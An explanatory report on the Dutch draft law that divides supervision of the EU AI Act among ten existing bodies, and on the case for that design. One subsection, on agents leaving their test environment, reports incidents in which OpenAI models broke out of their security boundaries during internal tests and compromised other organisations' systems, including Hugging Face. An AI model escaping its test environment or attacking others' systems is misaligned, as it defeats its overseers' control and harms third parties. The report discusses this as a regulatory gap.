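# The Dutch draft law on supervising the EU AI Act

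## What the AI Act leaves to member states and what the Netherlands published

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages over several years. The Act sets requirements for companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use certain AI systems, with stricter requirements for systems that pose greater risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission enforces part of the Act and the member states enforce the rest. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model".

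Each member state therefore has to decide who does its share of the work. On 20 April 2026, the Netherlands published a draft law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* (roughly, the AI Regulation Implementation Act), which would divide the work among ten existing bodies rather than create a new AI regulator.

### Why the bill contains so few rules for companies

EU laws come in two main kinds. A directive sets a result that each member state must reach by writing its own law. A regulation directly binds companies, public bodies and citizens across the EU, in the same words and from the dates in its text.

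The AI Act is a regulation, so Dutch hospitals and software firms must obey it whether or not parliament has passed a national law. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary (a junior minister) for the digital economy, told the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) in the letter accompanying the bill that the Dutch law would probably come late but the obligations would still apply (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026).

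The AI Act leaves mostly organisational matters to national law. Each member state can largely decide which office takes a complaint about a recruitment tool, for example, examines the software and, if necessary, issues a fine. The bill makes these decisions for the Netherlands.

The bill itself places few duties on companies. The clearest is in Article 7.1, which requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) to make sure that the system's documentation stays available to the authorities for the whole period that the AI Act prescribes, even if the company goes bankrupt or closes down before then. Article 18 of the AI Act already requires member states to provide for that situation. The other duties arise only once a company is dealing with a supervisor. It must follow the supervisor's orders and the conditions of any permission to test AI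 in real-world settings, and it may have to pay some of the supervisor's costs.

Some early coverage did not clearly distinguish the draft law from the AI Act. MLex's *Dutch government opens six-week consultation on AI law* (2026) states in its summary that the draft "criminalizes manipulative AI practices". Article 5 of the AI Act bans those practices, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The Dutch bill designates authorities to enforce the ban, and the fines they could impose are administrative, not criminal.

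### The four groups of rules

In the April letter Aerdts sorts the contents of the AI Act into four groups.

Prohibited practices are uses of AI that the EU considers too harmful to permit. For instance, a company may not use AI to scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet to fill a facial-recognition database. Two further bans take effect on 2 December 2026. They cover "nudifier" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The EU added both through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

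High-risk AI systems are legal but have to meet strict requirements, among them risk management, good data, technical documentation and human oversight. A system can end up in this group because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I of the Act covers the products: goods that EU law already regulates and that already need an outside inspection, such as a medical device with an AI component that helps to make a diagnosis. Annex III covers the uses. It names eight fields, with about 30 specific applications between them, and software that ranks job applicants is a typical one. (The Digital Omnibus has postponed the dates from which the high-risk requirements apply.)

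The transparency obligations in Article 50 require telling people that they are dealing with AI. A web shop's chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is one.

General-purpose AI models are models that can perform many tasks and that other developers build into their products. The April letter gives the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

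Most everyday software that uses some AI, such as a spam filter, falls into none of these groups. Article 4, on AI literacy among staff, is also separate from them. The Omnibus has weakened it from a duty to ensure that literacy to something that governments are to support.

In April, Aerdts said the Commission would supervise general-purpose models and the member states would supervise everything else. The Digital Omnibus has since given the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. RGPD's *Article 75*, a reproduction of the amended text, lists exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and systems provided by bodies such as police forces and financial institutions. On a plain reading, the AI Office now supervises a chatbot that a model developer offers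 under its own name, while the national supervisor remains responsible for a chatbot that a Dutch start-up has built on another company's model. The bill predates this change.

### What every member state has to arrange

Article 70 contains the core of what the AI Act leaves to member states. It requires each state to establish or designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority (European Commission, *Article 70*, official web version with the 2026 amendments).

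A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market and in use comply with the Act, and acts when they do not. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 70* quotes from a 2019 EU regulation on product controls, sounds circular: a national authority responsible for carrying out market surveillance on its territory. The idea comes from product safety, where inspectors take toys off the shelf and test them. As a rule, nobody needs a licence from the authority before launching an AI system. It checks systems after launch, on its own initiative or in response to a complaint.

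A notifying authority decides which independent organisations may test high-risk AI systems, reports them to the Commission and monitors them afterwards. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from one of these organisations, called notified bodies, before they can go on sale. Within Annex III, this is relevant only for biometrics, according to the April letter. In the other seven fields, providers may assess their own systems.

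Article 70 adds conditions for both kinds of authority:

- They must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias.
- One of the market surveillance authorities must act as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states.
- The state must give them adequate money, technology and people. That includes enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, and the state has to review those needs every year.
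- Every two years the state must report to the Commission on the money and staff its authorities have and on whether these suffice.

Other articles also require member states to lay down rules on penalties. Member states must publish a list of existing public bodies that protect fundamental rights, because Article 77 gives those bodies access to documentation about AI systems. The Dutch government published its list in the autumn of 2024. Each member state must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where supervisors advise developers on meeting the Act before a system is launched.

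The Act is much less prescriptive about who should do all this. For regulated products and financial institutions, its default is the existing supervisors, but a state may appoint others if it gives reasons. For policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes, it sets extra conditions, chiefly on independence. Otherwise, states may appoint "any kind of public entity", according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In principle, either a single AI authority or ten would have satisfied Article 70.

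### The publication of 20 April 2026

Aerdts put the bill and an explanatory memorandum on the government's consultation website, where anyone could comment for six weeks. Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026), the English announcement, gave 1 June as the closing date. According to a decision memo from Directie Digitale Economie, the digital economy directorate at the Ministry of Economic Affairs, bills that only implement EU law do not need an open consultation, but the ministry wanted one for this bill because of the public attention to AI.

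The April letter went to the House on the same day. Aerdts also wrote it on behalf of six other members of the government, who are responsible for the interior, justice, finance, social affairs, health and infrastructure. This gives some idea of how many ministries have a supervisor in the plan. The letter fulfilled a promise made in September 2025 to inform the House once the cabinet had decided how to organise the supervision.

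The government's stated aim was "pure and low-burden" implementation. Puck van den Bosch of the law firm Bird & Bird, in an analysis on Conventus Law, takes this to mean no additional substantive rules unless strictly necessary, and as little paperwork as possible where the Act leaves a state some choice. Van den Bosch adds that the Netherlands has not used the limited openings in the Act for extra national requirements. The text of the bill confirms this, though Article 7.1 comes closest to an exception. The aim covers only what the Netherlands adds, so the burden that the AI Act itself puts on companies stays the same.

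### The ten bodies

The government wants these ten to become market surveillance authorities:

- **AP** (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the data protection authority, which enforces the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. It would take the largest share of the work.
- **RDI** (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. It already oversees telecom networks and radio equipment, and it would be the single point of contact.
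- **AFM** (Autoriteit Financiële Markten), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers.
- **DNB** (De Nederlandsche Bank), the central bank, which also supervises banks and insurers.
- **NVWA** (Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit), the authority for food and consumer products, toys included.
- **NLA** (Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie), the labour inspectorate, which also checks equipment for professional use.
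- **ILT** (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport), the inspectorate for the environment and transport.
- **IGJ** (Inspectie Gezondheidszorg en Jeugd), the inspectorate for health care and youth care, which covers medical devices.
- **The procurator general at the Supreme Court**, head of the office that advises the country's highest civil and criminal court. This official would watch over AI in most of the judiciary.
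- **The president of the Council of State's judicial division**, who leads one of the highest administrative courts and would watch over AI in that court alone.

De Wijs (2026), in *Legislative proposal*, and the April letter both give a total of ten supervisors. Other writers mention eight, but not always the same eight. One way to reach eight is to count only the sector supervisors, leaving out the AP and the RDI because they would also coordinate the whole system. The software vendor Glacis (2026) counts this way when it writes of the AP, the RDI "and the eight", although its overview also includes the media regulator and the education inspectorate, neither of which is among the ten.

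*Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives a total of eight market surveillance authorities, "two of which" coordinate, but names ten. The total is correct only if it excludes the two court supervisors. Van den Bosch's analysis likewise has "all eight" authorities running the sandbox together. Neither firm explains its count, but both may have treated the court supervisors separately because Article 2.5 of the bill withholds the ordinary enforcement powers from them. The safe figure for comparing accounts is ten authorities, of which eight are sector supervisors.

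The supervisors are hard to count from the bill alone. Its main list of designations, Article 2.2, has seven names. Two of these are ministers, who stand in for the RDI and the ILT because those inspectorates belong to their ministries. The NVWA, the NLA and the IGJ are not on the list and get their role from a later chapter, which amends the product laws they already enforce.

### How a Dutch bill becomes law

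Consultation is an early step. While it runs, the government also collects mandatory assessments. Each intended supervisor reports whether it could carry out and enforce the law, the Ministry of Justice and Security checks the drafting quality, and an independent board assesses the regulatory burden. The Council for the Judiciary and the AP also advise on the bill, under which the AP would be the main supervisor.

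The ministry then revises the text and takes it to the cabinet. If the cabinet agrees, the bill goes to the Council of State for advice. The Council's advisory division, which advises on nearly every bill, is separate from its judicial division, the administrative court whose president is among the ten supervisors. For a similar bill, which implements the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the advice took about three months. The Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette, records that the cabinet sent that bill to the Council on 18 July 2025 and that the advice, which contained no comments, followed on 22 October.

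After dealing with the advice, the government can submit the bill to the House of Representatives. Aerdts set the condition that the money for the new supervision must be fully in place before the AI bill is submitted. The House debates the bill, may amend it and votes on it. The Senate can then accept or reject the bill but cannot amend it. If both chambers agree, the King and the responsible ministers sign the law, and the government publishes it in the official bulletin of acts, the *Staatsblad*.

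In the April text, the article on entry into force gives no date, only the letters "PM", the drafters' usual mark for something to fill in later. Until the bill takes effect, it gives the ten bodies neither the formal task of supervising the AI Act nor the powers to do so.

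## Which supervisor is responsible for which AI system

The Netherlands would designate the ten bodies, which means giving each one the legal authority to apply the AI Act. Under Article 2.2(3) of the Dutch government's bill, the bodies it lists may perform the tasks and use the powers that the AI Act gives a market surveillance authority.

The bill assigns supervisors almost entirely by reference to the AI Act, because a member state may not copy the provisions of an EU regulation into its own law. The government set out this rule in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to its bill on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The AI bill is therefore hard to follow on its own. Article 2.2 gives the AP points 1, 3, 4, 5(a), 5(d), 6, 7 and 8(b) of Annex III, and readers need the annex to see that these cover biometrics, schools, jobs, benefits, emergency services,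 the police, the border and elections.

The bill designates supervisors in two ways. Article 2.2 contains the general list of supervisors, which covers the uses in Annex III, the prohibited practices, the transparency obligations and AI literacy. Article 1.2 excludes high-risk AI in regulated products from that list. For those systems, the bill amends five existing product laws so that the supervisor of the product also supervises the AI inside it.

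The easiest way to find the supervisor of a high-risk system is to start with the product. If the AI is part of a toy or a lift, the law on toys or lifts determines the supervisor. If it is not part of any regulated product, the supervisor depends on the use its provider intends for it.

### AI in regulated products

Section A of Annex I lists twelve groups of products. The table below shows how the April letter to the Tweede Kamer divides these groups among supervisors, and which laws the bill would amend. The last column gives the ministry whose minister approves the organisations that certify these products.

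| Product group | Amended law (article of the bill) | Market surveillance authority | Notifying authority (minister) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machinery | Commodities Act (8.3) | NVWA (consumer), NLA (professional) | Health (consumer), Social Affairs (professional) |
| 2. Toys | Commodities Act (8.3) | NVWA | Health |
| 3. Pleasure craft and jet skis | Pleasure Craft Act (8.9) | ILT | Infrastructure |
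| 4. Lifts | Commodities Act (8.3) | NLA | Social Affairs |
| 5. Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Commodities Act (8.3) | NLA | Social Affairs |
| 6. Radio equipment | Telecommunications Act (8.2) | RDI | Economic Affairs |
| 7. Pressure equipment | Commodities Act (8.3) | NLA | Social Affairs |
| 8. Cableways | Cableway Installations Act (8.5) | ILT | Infrastructure |
| 9. Personal protective equipment | Commodities Act (8.3) | NVWA (consumer), NLA (professional) | Health (consumer), Social Affairs (professional) |
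| 10. Gas appliances | Commodities Act (8.3) | NVWA | Health |
| 11. Medical devices | Medical Devices Act (8.6) | IGJ | Health |
| 12. In vitro diagnostic devices | Medical Devices Act (8.6) | IGJ | Health |

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a product in this table is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the rules for that product must require an outside inspection.

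In a factory robot, the software that stops the arm when a worker comes too close is a safety component, but software that only works out the arm's fastest route probably is not. If the robot also needs an outside inspection, the NLA would supervise the safety software under the amended Commodities Act (Article 8.3 of the bill), because the robot is for professional use. Under the same article, the NVWA would supervise a robot mower for private gardens. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amends the EU's machinery regulation along with the AI Act, so this row of the table may still change.

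Diagnostic software that looks for tumours on a scan would come under the IGJ, through the amended Medical Devices Act (Article 8.6). The head of the IGJ would become the market surveillance authority for checking compliance, and inspectors would examine the software. The health minister would become the authority for enforcement and would formally hold the power to fine the software's maker.

The Commodities Act covers seven of the twelve groups, but the bill's amendment to it does not appoint a market surveillance authority. It only allows the minister to impose fines. The amended telecoms, cableway and pleasure craft laws, by contrast, each appoint the minister as market surveillance authority. The bill never names the NVWA or the NLA. Presumably both keep their existing role under the Commodities Act, because Aerdts writes in the April letter that the product supervisors get the new task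 on the basis of their existing powers. Since the AI Act requires member states to designate their authorities, it would be safer to state that role explicitly.

A toy can have two supervisors. Suppose a company sells a talking doll, and that its AI meets both conditions of Article 6(1). The NVWA would then check the doll against the high-risk requirements, under Article 8.3. But Article 1.2 takes only the high-risk rules off the general list. The bans and the transparency obligations stay on it, for products as for everything else, so the AP would deal with what the doll says to children. If the doll exploited a child's age in a harmful way, the AP could act under Article 2.2(1)(b), which covers the prohibited practices. Under Article 2.2(1)(e) it could also ask whether the child knows that a machine is talking. (The AI Act drops that duty where the fact is obvious, which with a doll it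 may well be.)

The table omits cars, trains and aircraft because they fall under section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission is to take those requirements into account when it writes further rules for such products. For now, the bill mentions the supervisors of these products only in connection with the regulatory sandbox. Article 4.1(7) allows a minister to designate them to take part.

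### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 2.2(1)(c) of the bill assigns supervisors for high-risk systems outside regulated products. It arranges the eight areas of Annex III in four numbered groups and splits two of the areas between different supervisors.

| Area of Annex III | Typical system | Market surveillance authority | Group in Article 2.2(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Facial recognition at a distance | AP | 1 |
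| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety software for a power grid | RDI or ILT | 2 |
| 3. Education | Exam proctoring | AP | 1 |
| 4. Employment | Ranking of job applicants | AP | 1 |
| 5(a). Essential benefits and services | Assessment of benefit claims | AP | 1 |
| 5(b). Creditworthiness | Credit scoring | AFM, DNB and AP | 3 |
| 5(c). Life and health insurance | Setting of premiums | AFM, DNB and AP | 3 |
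| 5(d). Emergency services | Triage of patients | AP | 1 |
| 6. Law enforcement | Estimate of a suspect's risk of reoffending | AP | 1 |
| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | Assessment of asylum applications | AP | 1 |
| 8(a). Administration of justice | Legal research tool for judges | Procurator general; president of the Council of State's judicial division | 4 |
| 8(b). Democratic processes | System meant to influence voters | AP | 1 |

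The AP appears in ten of the twelve rows and is the only supervisor in eight of them. It does not appear in the product table. Outside the financial sector, it would also supervise every prohibited practice and all the transparency obligations.

Part of the explanation is in RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the advice that the inspectorate and the AP gave the government in November 2024. Together with the other supervisors, they had examined who could supervise the high-risk systems in Annex III and the banned practices. They concluded that not every relevant sector supervisor could be equipped for the work, and that it would fit badly with some supervisors' existing tasks. One difficulty was that the AI Act covers the whole chain, from the company that builds a system to the organisation that uses it. Another was that the work is product supervision, and an inspectorate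 that judges schools, for example, has little experience of testing the software that schools buy.

The cabinet largely followed the advice. Aerdts argues in the April letter that most areas of Annex III belong only partly, or not at all, to a sector with its own supervisor. Dividing them up would have meant widening the mandates of several bodies, each of which would have needed to build its own knowledge of AI. The cabinet assigned the areas with an obvious supervisor to other bodies and the rest, which is most of the annex, to the AP.

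A CV-screening tool, for example, falls under point 4 of Annex III, so its supervisor would be the AP, under Article 2.2(1)(c), group 1. The AP would supervise both the vendor of the tool and the employer that uses it, because each authority covers development, sale and use within its areas. The labour inspectorate (NLA) would supervise lifts, pressure vessels and factory robots, but not hiring software. Not every tool that handles CVs is high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as putting all CVs into the same format, unless they profile people.

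A school's exam-proctoring system, which watches students through their webcams for signs of cheating, falls under point 3. The AP is again the supervisor, under the same group of Article 2.2(1)(c). If the software also tried to read the students' emotions, it would fall under Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans emotion recognition in education except for medical or safety reasons. The AP would still be the supervisor, but under Article 2.2(1)(b). The education inspectorate has no formal role in either case, but Aerdts expects the AP to make agreements with sector supervisors like it, since judging such a system also takes knowledge of the setting where people use it.

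Police software that helps to estimate whether a particular person will commit an offence is a high-risk system under point 6, unless it relies solely on profiling or personality traits, in which case it is a prohibited practice. The AP supervises both, the high-risk systems under Article 2.2(1)(c) and the prohibited ones under Article 2.2(1)(b).

Of these cases, the supervisor is least certain for software that runs a power grid. Such software falls under point 2 of Annex III if it serves as a safety component, for instance by preventing an overload that could endanger people. Article 2.2(1)(c), group 2, designates the ministers responsible for the RDI and the ILT for this area, without dividing it between them. A later ministerial regulation under Article 2.2(2)(b) will assign categories of infrastructure to each minister. Judging by the ministries' portfolios, electricity would probably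 go to the RDI, and roads and drinking water to the ILT.

Health care appears in both tables, so supervision may overlap. The IGJ supervises software that reads scans, and the AP supervises software that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first (point 5(d)). Triage software can also be a medical device, in which case both authorities may have a claim to supervise it. Members of the JA21 party asked which supervisor takes the lead when one application affects privacy, working relations and health care at once. Their question appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions from the House's digital affairs committee about the April letter. The bill contains no rule of precedence, but it requires the authorities to make agreements with one another.

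### Bans and transparency in every sector

Prohibited practices and transparency obligations are not tied to a particular sector. Aerdts gives one reason for having a single authority supervise the bans: a company can manipulate people in any market, including markets that no sector supervisor covers. Manipulation also often involves personal data, whose use the AP already supervises under the GDPR. On transparency, Aerdts adds that checking whether a company labels AI-generated content takes different technical knowledge from checking a high-risk system.

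Under Article 2.2(1)(e) of the bill, the AP would therefore supervise a web shop whose chatbot poses as a human employee. The consumer authority ACM might also step in. It is not among the ten supervisors, but it can already act when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers, and the bill does not change that power. If the chatbot belonged to a bank, a financial supervisor would be responsible instead of the AP, although the bill and the April letter differ on which one.

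This applies if the shop bought its chatbot from an ordinary software company. If the chatbot came from the developer of the underlying model, the supervisor may be the European Commission.

### Where the Commission's task ends

Suppose a company in Utrecht licenses a general-purpose AI model from an American developer and turns it into an assistant that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats the model and the assistant separately, each with its own provider. The American developer must document the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess and limit its systemic risks. The Commission supervises these duties. The Utrecht company is the provider of the assistant, which is a high-risk system under point 4 of Annex III, and the AP supervises the assistant as it does any other CV-screening tool.

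The division of responsibility is clear on paper, but a single investigation can easily involve both sides. If the assistant ranks women lower than men, the cause may be in the Utrecht company's instructions or in the model's training, and only the American developer can provide full information about the training. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a national authority that cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model may ask the Commission's AI Office to enforce access to that information. The AP would still handle the case, but it would depend on the AI Office for part of the evidence.

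If the American developer sells its own ranking assistant, the AI Office supervises it, because the AI Office alone supervises systems that share a developer with their model. That rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Two competing assistants could therefore run on the same model and do the same work for the same Dutch employers, with the AP supervising one and the AI Office the other. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

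Member states supervise some systems under exceptions to the AI Office's authority. If the same American developer put its model into a diagnostic device, which is a regulated product, the IGJ would supervise the device. The bill is older than the Omnibus, so its Article 2.2 still makes the AP the supervisor of every CV-screening tool, whoever made it. The AI Act takes precedence over Dutch law, so the AP would not gain power over the developer's own assistant, but a Dutch company that relied on the bill alone would wrongly conclude that the AP supervises it.

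In the House committee's questions, members of the PRO party asked who may act against the untargeted scraping of facial images, and pointed to press reports about Meta. The AP is generally responsible, under Article 2.2(1)(b), but for a system that is part of one of Meta's very large platforms, the supervisor would now appear to be the AI Office. It is also doubtful whether the ban on such scraping covers the reported conduct. The Guardian article that the members cited was about Meta collecting users' photos and posts for its AI. Training a general model on photographs is different from filling a facial-recognition database, and the GDPR is more likely to apply.

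#### Agents that leave their test environment

The division of tasks works for systems with a known maker and a known purpose. In *Autonome AI-agents, nationale veiligheid en overheidstoezicht*, Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked five members of the government on 25 September what happens when the danger comes from what an AI system does on its own. The questions followed incidents in which OpenAI models broke out of their security boundaries during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The first question is which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate, limit and, if necessary, immediately end such a threat, and on what legal basis.

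Nothing in Article 2.2 of the bill fits this case well. The models were not ranking applicants or assessing asylum claims, so Annex III offers no obvious basis. Nor were they a component of a regulated product. Article 5 bans specific practices, but not breaking into another company's computers. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system or model goes on the market. Point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, covers the software that a grid operator uses to keep its grid safe, but not software that attacks the grid from outside. It therefore would not cover the autonomous system Nicolaï asks about, which suddenly attacks vital Dutch infrastructure.

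That leaves the AI Office as the nearest supervisor under the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess those risks, protect the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It is debatable how far these duties apply while a model is still being tested internally. Even if read broadly, they are more likely to help the AI Office detect and investigate the problem than to let it stop an attack in progress.

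Most of Nicolaï's questions therefore concern other bodies, above all the intelligence services. A draft law on those services describes their work in terms of the people and organisations that pose a danger, and Nicolaï asks whom or what the services would investigate if nobody intended the harm. The question is fair, but it hardly shows a defect in the AI bill, because a law that designates market surveillance authorities for the AI Act cannot give them a task that the Act does not contain.

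Agents in everyday use raise a related problem that does fall within the bill. In an answer of 29 April, published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government acknowledged that it can become unclear who is responsible when AI assistants act independently. The AP had already warned in February about the security risks of agents such as OpenClaw. A general assistant has no fixed place in Annex III, because its user decides what it does. Article 25 of the AI Act partly solves this. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. An employer that tells a general assistant to rank applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, with the AP as its supervisor, possibly without realising it.

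### Who approves the certifiers

Regulated products already have notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify those products. The authority is usually a minister, and officials of one of the market surveillance authorities do the work. The bill extends these roles to AI. Under the amended cableway law, for example, an organisation that applies to certify cableways will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies, and the minister will be able to act against it if it later fails to meet them. In the committee's questions, PRO members asked which organisations the government would designate and how independent they must be. The bill names none because organisations have to apply for designation, and the AI Act sets the rules on their independence.

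Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics needs a new notifying authority to approve certifiers, because providers in the other seven assess their own systems. For example, a company that makes CV-screening software draws up its own documentation, declares that the software complies and puts it on the market. A provider of biometric systems may do the same only if it has fully applied the official European technical standards, or common specifications that the Commission has set in their place. If these do not exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it needs an outside assessment.

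Article 2.1 of the bill gives this role to the minister of economic affairs, and according to the April letter, RDI officials will carry it out. Under Article 2.2(1)(d), the same minister is also the market surveillance authority for the AI Act's rules on notified bodies. That article leaves out biometric systems intended for the police and for immigration and asylum authorities. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body for those systems. In the Netherlands, this would presumably be the AP. The AP could then certify a facial-recognition system for the police and later supervise the same system.

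### Blanks in the April text

The bill still leaves out some of the division of responsibilities, and at least one part looks like a mistake. The amended Pleasure Craft Act defines a high-risk system by reference to item 8 of Annex I, section A, which lists the EU's cableway rules. The rules for pleasure craft are in item 3. The drafters probably copied the definition from the cableway law, which has nearly the same wording. The error is easy to correct.

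Article 7.2, on the registration of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, contains only the placeholder "PM". The AI Act requires most providers of Annex III systems to register them in a European database, but systems in critical infrastructure must be registered nationally, so each member state needs its own register. The bill does not yet establish one or make anybody responsible for it. The maker of the grid software cannot tell from the April text where to register it, and who will supervise the maker also depends on a regulation that the minister has not yet issued.

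## The argument for using existing supervisors instead of one AI authority

Supervision of a law is decentralised when several authorities apply it, each with the power to decide in its own field. All ten Dutch bodies work nationally, so the term does not refer to regions here. The Netherlands could have chosen a simpler system by founding a new AI agency or making one existing regulator, such as the AP, responsible for the whole AI Act.

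A new AI agency would supervise software that looks for tumours on scans, CV-screening tools and web shop chatbots. The health inspectorate IGJ would still inspect the scan software as a medical device, so its maker would have two supervisors. The same would happen if the data protection authority AP supervised all AI, and the AP would also have to learn about lifts and pressure vessels. In a fully decentralised system, the IGJ would supervise the scan software and the labour inspectorate NLA would supervise the CV-screening tools. The government would still have to assign a supervisor for chatbots, because they are used in every sector.

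Under the Dutch government's bill, the IGJ supervises the scan software, and the AP supervises the CV tool and the chatbot. De Wijs calls this a hybrid model and describes the AP's role in it as central. The term fits because sectors with a suitable supervisor keep it, while nearly everything else goes to one body. Loyens & Loeff's analysis uses "decentralised" in its title, which is correct but describes only the sectors that keep their supervisors. Marcelin's "hybrid enforcement model" refers to the EU as a whole.

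### How the supervisors arrived at this design

Work on the design began in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, when the ministries asked the RDI and the AP how the Netherlands should organise the supervision. The RDI chaired a working group of supervisors on AI, and the AP already coordinated the supervision of algorithms. The two regulators sent interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024. The final version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens en Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), followed on 7 November 2024.

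Five authorities already inspected regulated products, and the advice kept all five. For the uses in Annex III, the AP and the RDI began with two options. The government could give each area to the sector supervisor whose work was closest to it, even if that meant changing the supervisor's role. Or it could give areas to one authority that could work across sectors and would draw on the sector supervisors' knowledge. The country would need such an authority in either case, because some areas, such as access to public services, do not fall under a single sector supervisor.

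The supervisors then held workshops and wrote a sheet on each area with the arguments for and against each candidate. They also mapped every candidate's purpose, mandate and powers. In most areas they opposed choosing the nearest sector supervisor, partly because the inspectorates are not set up to supervise products along the whole chain. Another reason was that the authority for the AI Act must judge risks to fundamental rights in the broad sense, including equal treatment, privacy and legal protection, while a sector inspectorate usually protects only a few specific rights.

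Aerdts took this advice as the starting point for the cabinet's decision. The argument in the April letter has four premises of unequal strength: organisations should deal with a supervisor they know, expertise on the sectors already exists, the AI Act points to existing supervisors for products and finance, and areas without a natural supervisor should go to one body.

### Keeping a familiar supervisor

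Aerdts's familiarity argument holds for a lift manufacturer, because the NLA already checks its lifts and would also check the AI in them.

Supervision would be more complicated for a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, answer customers' questions and rank job candidates. Under the draft, the central bank DNB would supervise the credit model, the financial conduct authority AFM the chatbot and the AP the recruitment tool. The bank already knows all three, so Aerdts's premise is true, but it would still have three supervisors for one law.

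The premise that organisations already know their supervisors is weakest for software companies. The AP and the RDI expected market surveillance to concentrate on providers, many of which may be outside the sectors where people use their systems. A start-up that makes exam-proctoring software has probably never met an education inspector. Schools have, but the bill makes the AP their supervisor for proctoring software. Schools also know the AP because it enforces the GDPR, but so do almost all organisations that handle personal data, so this is hardly a reason to prefer ten supervisors to one.

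In the Tweede Kamer's list of questions about the letter, the Christian Democratic CDA asked how companies and citizens would find out which supervisor they need. The bill addresses this with a single point of contact, run by the RDI. This follows the aim the AP and the RDI had set themselves of resolving the AI Act's complexity among supervisors rather than passing it on to the organisations they supervise. A good point of contact could achieve much of that. It would also make it less important for companies to know their supervisor beforehand, because they could always start at the same place.

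### Knowing a sector and knowing AI

The claim that the expertise already exists is easiest to test in finance, because the conduct supervisor, the AFM, has examined what the work would involve. Its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), a feasibility assessment requested by the finance minister, concluded that the AFM could carry out the law under certain conditions. But much of the work would be new. The AFM would have to examine the AI systems themselves, which rely on many different techniques. Financial law mostly contains general norms, such as sound business operations, while the AI Act sets more detailed requirements, including testing for bias, explaining a model's output and documenting how it works.

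The AFM said it could make almost no use of its existing product supervision to investigate, analyse and judge credit models, and would have to build new expertise. So far it had done only an exploratory study and a few closer examinations of AI at financial firms, but these had convinced it that its earlier estimate of the staff required was too low.

Aerdts declined to give sector inspectorates supervision of AI in education or employment, partly because each would have to build new expertise in AI. The AFM would have to do the same. The need for new expertise therefore cannot explain why the government gives the AFM a role but not the education inspectorate.

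The AP and the RDI made a better argument for the financial supervisors in 2024. The AI Act overlaps with financial law, and on some points a financial institution counts as compliant with the Act if it already meets the financial rules. An authority that enforces the AI Act at a bank must therefore interpret banking law as well. The AP and the RDI thought the two sets of rules could work together properly only if the same authority supervised both. This argument does not depend on the AFM's knowledge of AI.

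The plan is to pool the missing knowledge. The AP and the RDI wanted every product authority to know enough to judge the effects of AI in its own field, and to turn to the RDI for specialist help. Article 5.4 of the bill accordingly makes the RDI (through its minister) and the AP responsible for helping the others develop expertise. They may also build technical facilities and lend them out.

The design therefore depends on a more modest claim than the one in the letter, namely that AI specialists can help sector inspectors more easily than sector inspectors could help a central AI agency. That is plausible for lifts and medical devices, where inspectors have long experience of how the product can injure people. It is less obvious for a credit model, where most of what inspectors examine is software. Neither Aerdts nor the supervisors offer evidence either way. Members of the JA21 party pointed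 out in their questions that AI specialists are scarce. This is a good reason to pool them, but it also counts against a system in which ten bodies each need some of their own.

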